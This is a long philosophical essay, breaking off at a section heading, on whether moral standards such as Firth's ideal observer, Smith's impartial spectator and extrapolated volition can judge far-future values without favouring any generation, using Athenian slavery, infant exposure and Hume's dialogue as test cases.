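# Judging the far future by ideal observers and extrapolated values that belong to no generation

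## What it means for a standard to belong to no generation

Moral philosophers have often tried to separate what is good from what somebody happens to approve of by imagining a judge with more facts, less bias or more time to think, and using that judge's reactions as the standard. The ideal observer, Adam Smith's impartial spectator and extrapolated volition are all versions of this idea. These approaches are hard to apply to the far future, because the judge and the people being judged may live thousands of years apart and care about quite different things.

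Few dispute that values change. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* treats such change as a constant of human history. One of its clearest examples is the moral standing of slaves and women, whom most societies long considered inferior to adult, property-owning men. That view lost most of its hold over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, though it lingers in places. Danaher also complains that writers on the future tend to forget this history, expecting enormous technological change but judging the outcome by a fixed and rather culturally specific set of values.

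*Value drift* is change in a population's values over time, whatever its cause and whether or not it is an improvement. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, distinguishes improvements from changes in general, many of which improve nothing. A *drifted future* is one whose inhabitants hold values far from those of earlier generations.

Someone today might read a description of life in a future whose values have drifted from ours and call it a disaster. That verdict may be correct, or it may reflect only when the speaker was born. *Future of Values. Some reflections*, a University of Turku blog post, describes the gap as one between "valuable to us" and "valuable to them", and finds it difficult to say how anyone could use present values to determine what will be desirable in that future.

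Change alone does not prove the suspicion that moral judgments merely reflect their period. Danaher allows that there may be timeless moral truths, which people move closer to in some periods and further from in others. Beliefs about the planets have changed too, but that doesn't mean astronomy merely reflects the astronomer's period. The suspicion also requires that an equally informed and careful judge from another period would have reached a different verdict. One way to test this is to imagine improved versions of the judges. If the disagreement disappears once both judges have the facts, it came from ignorance, but if it persists, the judge's period is affecting the verdict.

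### Three ways of improving the judge

*Idealization* means imagining a mind with more facts, more reflection and less bias, then using its reactions as a standard. A juror might vote to convict when she would have voted to acquit if she had known that the main witness lied. Most people would trust the hypothetical vote over the real one. The three standards take this ordinary idea much further.

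The *ideal observer* is a hypothetical judge whom philosophers define by a list of traits. Roderick Firth's 1952 version, for instance, knows every non-moral fact, has no special interests or passions, and is otherwise normal. On this theory, to call an act right is to claim that such an observer, if one existed, would approve of it.

Smith's *impartial spectator* is a more modest figure, an imagined onlooker who is informed and has no stake in the matter. Smith judges conduct by whether this spectator would sympathize with it.

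*Extrapolated volition* is what an actual person or group would want if they knew more about the world and themselves, thought better and had grown further by their own standards. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a version covering all of humankind as the goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The underlying idea does not depend on such a machine existing.

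### The scheme, and three kinds of neutrality

One notation fits all three. Let v(t) be the values of people at time t, before any improvement; these are the *starting values*. Let E be an idealization, which takes a set of values and returns an improved set. Let f be some future, in enough detail to judge, and let J be the verdict that a set of values yields on it: good, bad or undecided. The standard is then

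J(E(v(t)), f).

We start with the values people hold at some date, improve them, and work out what the improved values imply about f. The people whose values we start with are the *extrapolation base*.

Something has to fill the place of v(t). Yudkowsky says that in his own proposal the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self" and cannot begin at the summit. The definition of the ideal observer lists traits and mentions no population, but the observer also needs v(t), as the source of its dispositions. A being with all the facts and no dispositions would not react to anything, so it could not approve of anything.

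Someone who calls such a standard neutral between generations could mean at least three things.

*Neutral wording* is the weakest sense in which a standard can belong to no generation. It requires that the standard's definition name no date or generation. "What fully informed people would approve of" meets this requirement, but "what fully informed Victorians would approve of" does not.

*Neutral membership* requires the extrapolation base to include people of every era. Yudkowsky's proposal does not meet this requirement, because he starts from humanity's billions "as they exist today". A reader's comment on the Arbital page lists other possible bases, including all humans who have ever lived and the people who would have existed in future generations. Neither of these meets the requirement alone, but the two together come close.

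A standard has a *neutral result* if it gives the same verdict whichever era's values it starts from. In symbols, J(E(v(t)), f) = J(E(v(u)), f) for any two dates t and u in the range under consideration.

A standard can easily have neutral wording without producing a neutral result. Suppose we call a future good if the people judging it would approve of it after correcting all their factual mistakes. This definition mentions no date, and any generation could have written it. Now suppose one population values glory in battle for its own sake and wrongly believes that wars are short and kill few people, while another values peace for its own sake. Both judge a future of ten thousand years without war. Correcting factual mistakes removes the first population's false belief about wars but not its love of glory, which isn't a factual mistake. So the first population still judges the future to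 be bad, and the second judges it to be good. A stronger idealization might also remove the love of glory, but the wording alone doesn't guarantee this.

Pooling the two populations makes the membership neutral and produces a single verdict, but under a simple head count that verdict depends on how many people each population contributes. If there are three lovers of glory for every lover of peace, the long peace is judged bad. If the ratio is reversed, it is judged good, even though the two eras disagree exactly as much as before.

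A standard that names a date gives a neutral result only if the answer stays the same when a different date is used. If the standard is what well-informed Americans of 1800 would approve of, everyone who applies it, in any century, gets the same answer, but that answer could still change if another date replaced 1800.

One route to a neutral result is *convergence*, in which different starting values become the same after idealization. If E(v(t)) and E(v(u)) are the same set of values, they must yield the same verdict on every future. But two sets of idealized values can also differ in many ways and still yield the same verdict on a particular f. For example, a future of pointless agony for everyone would presumably be bad by most sets of idealized values. A neutral result in such easy cases is therefore poor evidence of convergence, and it gives little help with a drifted future whose inhabitants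 are flourishing by their own standards and repellent by someone else's.

A standard can also be neutral in two trivial ways. J might return "undecided" for every future, in which case no era's values make any difference but the standard gives no guidance. Or E might replace v(t) with a fixed list of approved values, in which case every starting point leads to the same verdict, but the verdict belongs to whoever wrote the list. Henry Sidgwick met a similar pair of hazards in his search for self-evident moral principles in *Methods of Ethics*, where some doctrines merely led back to common opinion, with all its imperfections, and others led round in a circle. A useful standard must avoid both constant indecision and a fixed list, and still give a neutral result on futures that people actually disagree about.

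### An older neutrality about time

Sidgwick is also associated with a different principle, which is easy to confuse with the ones above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) describes his *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, as in many ways the culmination of classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A utilitarian has to decide whose happiness to count, and Sidgwick asks how far to consider posterity when its interests seem to conflict with those of people now alive. He answers that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Posterity therefore counts as much as contemporaries do, though he allows for uncertainty about how present actions will affect it.

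We can write the value of a whole history as a sum over dates s, with each date's benefits b(s) multiplied by a weight w(s). Temporal neutrality is the claim that w(s) is the same for every s. This settles how much a benefit counts given when it occurs, but not what a benefit is. Sidgwick had already decided, at a particular point in history, that b measures happiness.

Temporal neutrality is independent of whether a standard has a neutral result. Temporal neutrality concerns Sidgwick's s, the date of the people who benefit, while a neutral result concerns the t in v(t), the date of the values that determine what counts as benefiting them. The warlike population from the earlier example could accept temporal neutrality simply by holding that a glorious death in the year 10,000 is worth as much as one today. They would then give the far future its full weight and still condemn the long peace.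 Conversely, if the idealized values of every era happened to favour nearer benefits over later ones, a standard could have a neutral result and violate temporal neutrality.

### Four starting points

To see whether a standard has a neutral result one has to vary t, and four values of t cover a wide range.

Slavery in Athens in the fourth century BC is a better-documented test than Arbital's caricature of an ancient Greek who would instruct a superintelligent machine to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Even on slavery, v(t) is not uniform. Danaher cites a passage of Aristotle's *Politics*, written in that century, as a sign that some people contested the received view of who was inferior to whom. An idealization might strengthen the minority's position or the majority's, and the notation does not determine which.

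Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, while others would see federal law imposing a few people's philosophical opinion on every state. He supposes that most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and that some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. More information therefore need not bring an earlier judge closer to a later one, because a true fact about a reform's consequences can turn a supporter against it.

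The present gets no special standing, and it may look as bad from another standpoint as 1800 looks from ours. Yudkowsky's guesses at ordinary practices that a later age might class with slavery include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

Descendants shaped by long competition do not exist and perhaps never will, so we have to infer their values from the mechanisms that would shape them. A blog post called *the future of values* sets out several. Some involve deliberate change. Where genetic technology, drugs or the copying of human minds into software makes minds easy to alter, employers and parents have reasons to alter them, and many changes that make a person more useful to someone else also change what that person wants. Selection would change a population's values even without deliberate alteration. Suppose two groups of equal size hold different values, every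 child copies its parents' values perfectly, and one group grows by ten per cent more than the other in each generation. After fifty generations the faster group outnumbers the slower by about 117 to 1, so almost everyone holds its values, although nobody has changed their mind, learned a fact or considered an argument.

Danaher considers the objection that people today cannot fill in v(t) for Athens, let alone for the descendants, because they are stuck inside the moral outlook of their own time. He replies that historians and anthropologists regularly describe outlooks they do not share. A historian of science, for example, can work out what it was like to believe in an earth-centred universe without believing in one. This reply seems good enough for Athens and 1800, where there are texts to work from. It is weaker for the descendants, whose values are a conjecture, so any verdict that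 depends on the details of those values deserves less confidence.

### Why the range of eras matters

A result is neutral relative to a range of dates, and widening the range makes neutrality a stronger requirement. If all four starting points yield the same verdict on f, then so do the three from history and the present, but those three can agree on a verdict while the descendants' starting point yields a different one.

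How much stronger the wider demand is depends on what the first three groups have in common, which is a great deal. *The future of values* treats genetic sameness between generations as a kind of safety net that has so far prevented anyone from eroding what is basic to being human, and that new technology could remove. The three groups also share ideas, since educated Americans of 1800 read Greek authors and the present inherits laws and arguments from both periods. If idealized Athenians, idealized Americans of 1800 and idealized people of today all approved of some future, the reason could be that the future is good, but it could equally be their common biology and the ideas they share.

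Recent changes in values that we approve of are weak evidence that our descendants' values will keep moving in the same direction. Reducing Suffering's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* compares this inference to an invented story in which tails grow longer over time and an observer concludes that they will keep growing forever. The essay's default expectation is that posthuman descendants will differ from present humans about as much as present humans differ from the mammals of 50 million years ago, and that their values will differ equally. The figure is a guess, but even a small fraction of that difference would exceed the difference between ancient Athens and the present.

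To exclude the descendants because competition has corrupted them is to judge their values by some v(t), most likely the judge's own. They may indeed be corrupted, but a fair exclusion needs a reason that does not already assume the earlier values were better. One such reason would be that the descendants' values rest on factual errors that idealization would remove. Selection of the kind in the fifty-generation example provides no such reason, because the slower-growing group made no fewer mistakes than the faster-growing one.

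Agreement among past and present eras would still be useful, because it would show that a verdict is not merely modern. But people in a future whose values had drifted could object that everyone consulted came, by their standards, from practically the same era.

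## The ideal observer and the requirement that he be normal

Of the three standards, the ideal observer looks hardest for future people whose values have drifted to dismiss as an ancestor's opinion. Its definition lists mental traits and mentions no people, so it doesn't seem tied to any era. Whether it is depends mostly on one trait, the requirement that the observer be normal.

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951, usually cited as 1952), Firth offered ideal observer theory as an account of what ethical statements mean. In the general form that Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to apply an ethical word to something is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The reaction is some kind of approval for "right" and some kind of disapproval for "wrong".

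Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that on these theories the observer's approval makes an act right, rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, compares the issue to Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether actions are good because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are good. If the approval comes first, the observer must approve for some reason other than the act's being right. This is why Firth's observer knows only the non-ethical facts. If it also knew which acts were right, the theory would assume the answer it was supposed to supply.

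Firth's theory is dispositional, meaning that it concerns how an observer would react, whether or not any such observer exists. Harman explains such theories by comparing them with colour. A red object may look orange in yellow light, but it is still red, because it would look red to normal observers in good light. Similarly, an act can seem hateful to biased or uninformed witnesses and still be right, if impartial people who knew all the facts would favour it.

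Firth also calls the theory absolutist. Campbell (2018) explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* that Firth means "not relativistic", and that a relativistic analysis contains terms, such as "I" or "my", whose meaning varies with the speaker. If "slavery is wrong" meant "I disapprove of slavery", a modern critic who asserted it and an Athenian slaveholder who denied it could both be telling the truth. On Firth's analysis they contradict each other, because they make opposite claims about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that the theory can account for real moral disagreement because it is both absolute and dispositional. A standard for the far future needs this feature, since otherwise people thousands of years apart could not disagree about whether a future was good.

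### Five traits that name no era

Firth finds the ideal observer's traits by asking what makes someone a competent moral judge. We discount a judge's verdict if he did not know the circumstances or had something to gain, and the ideal observer is a judge in whom such faults have been corrected as far as possible. Kawall quotes a list of the theory's merits from Richard Brandt, a philosopher who criticized Firth's version and defended his own. One is that the theory explains why we reject our own earlier moral opinions when we think they came from self-interest, inconsistency or lack of information.

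The observer has five special traits:

- It is omniscient about non-ethical facts. It knows everything about an act and its consequences except whether the act is right.
- It is omnipercipient. It can vividly imagine any situation, including what the situation is like for each person in it.
- It is disinterested, with no stake of its own in the outcome.
- It is dispassionate, so that no grudge or attachment sways it.
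- It is consistent, and reacts in the same way to cases that are alike.

In all other respects it is normal.

The ideal observer's omniscience does not favour any period's knowledge, since he knows as much about the year 10,000 as about 1800. It is sometimes hard to separate non-ethical facts from ethical judgments. Calling a soldier a coward partly reports what he did and partly criticizes him, and people with different values might separate the two parts differently. Still, most of the facts that matter in an argument about slavery, such as what slaves suffer and what they are capable of, are clearly non-ethical.

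Omnipercipience names no era either, though it is a further question whether one mind could grasp every life.

Disinterest rules out favouring an era because it is one's own. An observer with money invested in the plantations of 1800 would not be disinterested. But an observer who prefers warlike ages to peaceful ones, wherever they occur and whoever wins, has no stake in any of them. Disinterest therefore excludes an era's interests but not its values. Similarly, dispassion removes hatred of a particular slave but need not remove a general contempt for the weak. Consistency restricts only the pattern of the reactions, so an observer who approves of enslaving prisoners of war in every case would meet the requirement.

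The five traits refer to no particular time, but they leave the observer without any desires. Harman remarks that twentieth-century discussions tended not to consider why impartial spectators would care about anything. In the notation of the previous section, the five traits describe the idealization E, and the word "normal" supplies the starting values v(t).

### Normal for whom?

A reaction is normal only by comparison with the reactions of some population. The analogy with colour makes this easy to overlook. Human colour vision has presumably changed very little since ancient Athens, so we can call a cloak red without specifying which century's observers count as normal. But normal reactions to slavery have changed a great deal, so a judgment about slavery can depend on which century's reactions we use.

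"Normal" might mean normal for the human species. Campbell's paraphrase of Firth's last trait as "otherwise human" fits this reading. The observer would then have whatever dispositions human beings share, presumably including some sympathy with suffering and some attachment to kin. This is the most promising way to keep the observer from depending on an era, because Athenians, Americans of 1800 and people today all belong to one species and would therefore share the same observer.

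But dispositions so widely shared may not settle much. Most people feel some sympathy for strangers and more for their own group, and only particular upbringings turned that mixture into abolitionism or a defence of slavery. The observer may have no view about slavery if we take away everything that upbringing adds, and if we leave some of it in, we have to say whose upbringing it was. Averaging over everyone who has ever lived would bring back the problem of the head count.

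A mixture of shared and local dispositions does not obviously avoid the problem. Patkowski finds such a mixture in the work of the philosopher John McDowell, who also ties moral values to human responses, and argues that it leads to metaethical relativism, the view that the truth of a moral judgment is in some sense relative to local practices. Patkowski thinks McDowell can answer the worries this raises. But one of them is that people in one society may be unable to meaningfully condemn what another society does, and a judge of distant eras must be able to condemn the practices of other societies.

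The species reading runs into more trouble with descendants shaped by long competition. Suppose selection has left them feeling no distress at a stranger's pain. If "normal" means normal for *Homo sapiens*, the standard excludes their reactions by definition and is still tied to a period, though a very long one. If it means normal for the speaker's own species, whose reactions count depends on who is speaking, which makes the theory relativistic in the sense that Firth wanted to avoid.

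The observer could instead be normal for a particular culture, meaning a typical member of it who knows the facts and has no bias. Using the speaker's culture makes the theory relativistic again. Using the culture being judged gives everyone the same answer about Athens, but then each society is judged only by a corrected version of its own values. If nearly everyone in some future society came to value servitude for its own sake, the observer would value it too, and earlier generations would have no standing to object.

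Finally, we could drop the clause and count any mind with the other five traits as an ideal observer. This would keep out every era's values, but it would leave few verdicts, if any. A mind that enjoys suffering, no matter who suffers, would qualify, because this taste is not a personal stake or a grudge and the mind could indulge it with complete consistency. Under the definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so this one mind's disapproval would be enough to stop an act of kindness from being right.

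### When ideal observers disagree

Even if everyone agreed on the population, normal people within it would still differ from one another. Brandt raised this objection in 1955, in the journal that had published Firth's paper. Two observers could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently because of their upbringing.

One observer might have grown up feeling that breaking an oath is among the worst things a person can do, and the other thinking of oaths as useful conventions. Both consider a man who breaks an oath to spare a stranger some pain. They agree about what he did, why he did it and what came of it. The first still recoils and the second approves, though neither has made a factual mistake or has anything to gain.

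Firth published a reply the same year, and Brandt followed it with a short comment. The definition leaves a defender of the theory two ways to respond. One is to deny that ideal observers could differ like this. Perhaps someone who knew exactly how she came to feel horror at broken oaths, and who could vividly imagine growing up without it, would stop feeling it. Ideal observers would then converge, but this is a psychological claim that the list of traits does not guarantee. The other is to accept the disagreement and work out what it means for the word "right".

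If we read the definition literally, an act is right when every ideal observer would approve of it and wrong when all of them would disapprove. If they disagree about an act, it is neither right nor wrong. If they disagree about every act, no act is right or wrong, and everyone who has ever called an act right was mistaken.

If ideal observers disagree about only some acts, the same definition gives a partial morality, in which some moral questions have an objectively correct answer and others do not. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson, who described this in 1984 as an intermediate view. The view is attractive for judging across time because, if the observers come from every era, any verdict they all share is neutral between eras.

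The drawback of requiring every kind of observer to agree is that admitting a new kind can remove verdicts but never add any. If, for example, each kind independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving of an act, four kinds would all approve about 66 per cent of the time, twenty kinds about 12 per cent, and fifty kinds about half of one per cent. The actual decline would be slower because the observers would not be independent, since those from human eras share their biology and many of their ideas. But the verdicts most likely to remain are the easy ones, which we could reach without an ideal observer.

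The remaining response is to make rightness relative to a class of observers. An act is right for Athenians if every ideal observer with an Athenian upbringing would approve of it. A class can even have only one member, so that an act is wrong for you if your own idealized self would disapprove of it. This view is more demanding than the relativism that counts whatever a society approves of as right for that society. If Athenians approved of a practice only because of a factual mistake, it would be wrong even for them. But when a modern critic says that slavery is wrong and an idealized Athenian says that it is right, they are now talking about different classes of observers, so they no longer have the disagreement that Firth's theory was meant to preserve.

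### Slavery before two observers

We can see how much depends on the clause by asking two observers whether Athenian slavery was wrong. Both have Firth's five special traits, but one is otherwise normal for Athens in the fourth century BC and the other for today.

The Athenian observer is already very different from an actual Athenian. If slavery's defenders relied on false beliefs about what slaves could understand or manage, this observer does not share them. It owns no workshop and no share in a silver mine, so it gains nothing from slave labour. It can also fully imagine what a mother feels when a buyer takes her child away. These changes might well have turned many real Athenians against slavery.

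Whether the five traits turn the ideal observer against slavery depends on what his approval of it rested on. Suppose a normal Athenian believed, as a basic attitude rather than a conclusion from facts, that the free life of citizens matters more than the comfort of those who make it possible, and that a defeated enemy has no claim to live as he pleases. The five traits would not remove these attitudes, so the Athenian observer could feel everything the slave feels and still rank it below the citizen's leisure. A modern observer with the same facts, but raised to treat people as equals, would disapprove.

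Perhaps Athenian attitudes were not like this, and Athenians would have stopped approving of slavery once they knew the facts. Then both observers would condemn slavery, and the verdict would have better support than modern disapproval alone could give it. We cannot work out from the definition of the ideal observer whether Athenian approval would have survived, because that depends on the psychology of people who are long dead.

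Requiring the observer to be normal also favors some Athenians' views over others. If "normal" means typical, the dissent that Danaher finds reflected in Aristotle is abnormal, and the definition excludes it before the observer has considered anything. It is also unclear who counts as typical. Athens held a great many slaves, and an observer with the dispositions of a typical slave might judge slavery quite differently from one with those of a typical citizen. Somebody has to decide whether the reference population includes slaves, and that decision is uncomfortably close to the question the observer was supposed to answer.

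If the two observers disagree, a literal reading of Firth's definition implies that Athenian slavery was neither right nor wrong. The relativist version implies that it was right for Athens and wrong for today. Many readers will take either result as a refutation of the theory, and they may be right to. But these readers also had a modern upbringing, so their confidence that slavery was wrong for everyone cannot on its own show that the modern observer is the better judge.

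Kawall holds that an act can be wrong even if the agent was morally justified in doing it, given what that agent could have known. An ideal observer could therefore condemn slavery without blaming an Athenian whose ignorance was not his own fault. This distinction solves only part of the problem, because it applies to slaveholders who lacked the facts and the Athenian observer has all of them.

### Building the motive into the definition

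If "normal" causes trouble because it brings in a whole population's dispositions, one remedy is to write a single suitable disposition into the definition instead. Benevolence is the obvious candidate and has a long history in theories of this kind. Harman describes how Francis Hutcheson used it in the eighteenth century. Hutcheson thought that people are innately disposed to like others' happiness and dislike their unhappiness. His spectators therefore favour an act because it makes people happy, and their favour makes the act right.

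Firth considered adding love and compassion to his list but decided against it. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he says that including them would not be a logical mistake, but that he is not inclined to think they necessarily make a person a better moral judge. He thinks they are useful to a judge because of the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them, and the observer already has both. This is plausible only because Firth also requires the observer to be normal, and a normal person already has some sympathy; without that requirement, something else would have to make the observer care.

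Campbell drops the requirement that the observer be normal and adds the requirement that he be benevolent. On his theory, something has moral value if and only if, and because, it produces a suitable response in an observer who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and "otherwise minimal". A properly informed observer knows all the relevant facts. A benevolent one cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. A minimal one has the simplest psychology that could have the other three traits. The only responses that count are attitudes for which truth is not the only standard of correctness, which excludes the observer's beliefs.

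The minimal observer needs no reference population, and Brandt's objection is much weaker against him, because two observers with the same facts, the same single concern and no upbringing have few ways to differ. He also cares about all conscious creatures, so he would fully count the welfare of descendants who were no longer human, even if they shared none of our values.

But benevolence is still a starting value. The observer has it before considering any facts, and uses the facts only to work out which things to favour. In the earlier example of a population that values glory in battle for its own sake, Campbell's observer would count the glory only so far as it contributed to somebody's welfare, and would presumably approve of ten thousand years of peace if people flourished in them. Benevolence here works much like a fixed list with one entry, so the lovers of glory could reasonably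 reply that the definition had decided the matter against them in advance.

Hutcheson's psychology suggests the defence that benevolence, if innate, belongs to every human era and is not just a modern preference. But Harman objects that general benevolence is usually a feeble motive, much weaker than people's aversions to killing, stealing and lying. A normal human being has all these dispositions, so selecting benevolence and discarding the rest is a choice, even if benevolence can be found in every century. Descendants shaped by competition might also lack benevolence altogether.

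Campbell makes the choice openly. He argues for a revised concept of moral value, chosen for its theoretical advantages, and rejects the method of analysing what people already mean by moral words. He also accepts the consequences, which include a non-standard form of utilitarianism and Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. These arguments make the theory more than an arbitrary list, but its verdicts then have no more authority across eras than the arguments for benevolence do.

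Kawall sketches a variant on which an act is right if and only if an unimpaired, omniscient and virtuous observer would deem it right. He notes that this requires an independent account of the virtues. Otherwise the definition would be circular, explaining what is right by appeal to an observer whose qualities we had picked out as good. It also matters whose account we use. Some societies have counted courage in war or obedience to a master as virtues, and observers with different virtues may approve of different things.

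His main concern is how ordinary people could know what such an observer would think. He replies that we can know this without sharing its point of view, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation. We can also learn from moral exemplars. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She treated the suffering of others as important and paid no attention to bizarre facts about distant galaxies, which gives us some reason to expect that a virtuous ideal observer would do the same.

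This defence is reasonable for everyday cases within one society, where people broadly agree about who the exemplars are, but it is less convincing across eras. We can check a prediction about a bat against what the bat does. We have no such check for an ideal observer, so we cannot tell whether our predictions are reliable or merely agree with one another. Kawall says that torture would produce a negative attitude in an ideal observer, just as it does in us. Athenian courts, however, generally admitted a slave's testimony only if it was obtained by torture. An Athenian who reasoned in Kawall's way, from his own reactions and those of the people he most admired, could have been equally confident that the ideal observer had no objection to this practice.

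## The impartial spectator and the customs of his time

Campbell's benevolent observer needs no reference population, because Campbell writes the observer's motive into the definition. The impartial spectator in Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), by contrast, has ordinary human feelings, and each of us models him on the people we have lived among. Smith can therefore explain where the spectator's starting values come from, while Firth only calls his observer "normal". The drawback is that the people anyone has lived among all belong to roughly one period.

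### Building a spectator out of neighbours

Smith begins with sympathy, by which he means sharing any feeling, not only sorrow. Suppose a farmer rages at a neighbour whose cattle have trampled his barley. A bystander imagines being in the farmer's place and compares the anger he would feel with the anger he sees. On Ben-Moshe's account of the theory, the bystander approves if the two match and disapproves if they don't.

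The farmer has watched other people's quarrels too, and he learns that they judge him as he judges them. Society is like a mirror in which he sees his own conduct. But some of the people watching are unreliable. One has not heard that the farmer left his gate open, and another is the neighbour's brother. Someone who only wanted praise might not mind, but Smith thinks people also want to deserve it. The farmer therefore imagines an onlooker who knows what happened and has no connection with either side, and asks whether that person could share his anger. He forms this figure gradually, from what he has observed of himself and others. Imagining the onlooker also tends to calm him, because his anger is weaker when he sees it through someone else's eyes.

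Smith describes a series of courts. Actual people judge us first, and we can appeal from them to an imagined spectator, whom he calls the man within the breast. God, "the all-seeing Judge of the world", is above both, in a passage that AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* quotes. Firth said that any plausible description of his ideal observer would partly describe God, so his observer roughly corresponds to Smith's highest judge. The man within judges by feeling what a person in that situation would feel, so he is neither omniscient nor dispassionate.

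David Hume, Smith's friend, had already proposed a related device in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). We sympathize more with people near us than with people far away, so if everyone reported only his own feelings, we would constantly contradict one another. Hume thinks we avoid this by judging from "steady and general points of view", especially by considering how a person's character affects those who have dealings with him. A man may feel more affection for his faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without thinking the servant's character more admirable. This corrects one distortion that time produces, the weakness of our feelings about the long dead, but it doesn't settle which of Brutus's qualities deserve admiration.

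In both accounts, people judge with feelings they have developed in company, and these feelings differ from one period to another. Smith observes that Cicero could weep before the whole Senate without disgrace, but that the same tears from the elder Cato, a century earlier, would have seemed improper. An impartial spectator from Cato's generation and one from Cicero's may therefore disagree about whether Cicero should have controlled himself during a speech, even though neither has a stake in the case and both know why he is crying. With Firth we could at least hope that "normal" picks out something common to the whole species, but Smith's procedure starts from whoever happens to be nearby.

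### Smith on the exposure of infants

Smith knew that upbringing affects judgment, and he devoted Part V of his book to custom and fashion. He starts with beauty. He thinks only habit explains why builders put the Doric capital on a pillar eight diameters high and the Ionic on one of nine, although people brought up with these rules believe they come from nature. He adds that few people know the tastes of remote ages well enough to compare them impartially with those of their own. He is writing about architecture, poetry and music, but the remark is awkward for a moral theory that relies on an impartial judge.

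Smith expects morality to resist custom better than taste does. Moral sentiments rest on the strongest human passions, so that "though they may be somewhat warpt, [they] cannot be entirely perverted". No upbringing could reconcile us to Nero's character. People who grow up amid violence and deceit keep some sense that these things are wrong, but lose the sense of how wrong they are.

Smith considers most differences between ages and countries fairly harmless. Peoples who live with hunger and danger admire self-command, while secure and prosperous ones admire humanity, and he thinks each preference broadly suits its circumstances. This offers a way to reconcile the two Roman spectators. If each took full account of the conditions in which Cicero and Cato lived, both might approve of tears in one man and restraint in the other, because they would be applying the same standard to different circumstances.

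Smith is harder on particular practices. Nearly all the Greek states, including Athens, allowed parents to abandon unwanted newborns to hunger or wild animals. He guesses that the practice began among people too poor to feed their children, for whom it was pardonable. Later Greeks continued it for mere convenience, and their philosophers, who should have known better, defended it as useful to the public. Smith says that Aristotle recommended it in many cases and that Plato nowhere condemned it. He concludes that if custom could sanction this, it could sanction almost any particular practice, however bad.

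Smith argues that custom can never corrupt a people's general style of behaviour to the degree seen in the exposure of infants, because no society could last a moment if people usually behaved that way. This is plausible, but it rules out very little. A society can survive while enslaving a large minority, if most of its members keep their commitments to one another and raise enough children. A population that competition had made ruthless toward outsiders would also survive.

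We might also ask how Smith knows that the Greeks were mistaken, since his own upbringing shaped his sentiments too. His best argument appeals to feelings that the Greeks presumably shared. An infant's helplessness moves even an enemy to compassion, so a parent who abandons an infant goes against a sentiment that custom neither created nor abolished. A Greek who noticed this could have condemned exposure without relying on the customs of eighteenth-century Scotland. But Plato and Aristotle were among the most reflective Greeks, and by Smith's own account Aristotle reflected on the practice and found reasons in favour of it.

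### Hume's Athenians and Frenchmen

Hume, in *A Dialogue* (1751), is more hopeful about the same custom. A traveller named Palamedes describes a country whose most admired citizen, Alcheic, married his sister, killed his own child, helped stab a friend and benefactor to death, and finally hanged himself to general applause. The narrator protests that such manners are scarcely compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he was describing the Greeks and had added the murder of Julius Caesar, and that every detail could be true of an Athenian of the highest merit.

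The narrator retaliates by describing the French to an imaginary Athenian audience. He says they boast of seducing their friends' wives and take pride in serving a king who oppresses them. They will kill a close friend over a joke, yet suffer any torture rather than take their own lives. Some parents lock up several children for life so that another can inherit everything. He supposes the Athenians would ask whether this was a human society at all. Palamedes accepts the description and says it proves his point that moral judgments depend mainly on fashion, custom and law.

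The narrator denies this. He points out that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, though both rise in the same mountains and gravity pulls both downhill. Similarly, he says, people have only ever praised a quality because they found it useful or agreeable, either to the person who has it or to others. They disagree because their circumstances differ or because they are mistaken about consequences. An Athenian father would say that he exposed his child out of love, since he thought the poverty it would inherit was worse than a death it could not fear. If anyone had clearly shown the ancients how much harm assassination does, they would have stopped admiring it.

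This amounts to a claim that values converge. Once we correct people's reasoning and enlarge their experience, E(v(t)) should be much the same for Athens and for France. But Hume also admits that custom can make people care more about the useful or the agreeable, and more about themselves or about society. Two peoples could therefore agree about all the facts and about why qualities deserve praise, and still reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. In one of his examples, men and women mix freely, which makes life pleasanter and marriages less faithful. Suppose everyone puts the gain in pleasure at 4 and the loss in usefulness at 3. A people who weigh the two equally will approve of the custom, because 4 − 3 = 1, while a people who count usefulness double will disapprove, because 4 − 6 = −2.

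Hume's narrator concludes that custom chiefly affects manners and graces, especially those of the young, and that the merit of later life is almost the same everywhere. He lists integrity, humanity, ability and knowledge among its main parts. But people who all admire humanity may disagree about who should receive it. The dialogue contains an example. The orator Demosthenes needed to prove that a woman had been living in her brother's house, and the only evidence he could offer was one physician's word and the torture of her slaves. Hume uses the case to show how secluded respectable Greek women were, but does not comment on the torture.

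Palamedes raises one more objection, about what he calls artificial lives. The ancient philosopher Diogenes tried to depend on nobody and indulged his appetites in public. The seventeenth-century mathematician and religious writer Pascal tried to keep his dependence constantly in mind and refused himself innocent pleasures. Each was widely admired in his own age. The narrator replies that an experiment that succeeds in air may fail in a vacuum, and that nobody can predict what will please people who have abandoned common reason. Hume's claim of uniformity therefore applies to people who live by ordinary maxims, and it might not apply to a future society organized around a religion or a philosophy.

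Smith's warning about particular practices is probably more useful for judging such a society than Hume's reassurance about general merit. A visitor might find the people kind, learned and honest, as visitors to Athens might have, and still overlook something they do to infants.

### Open and closed impartiality

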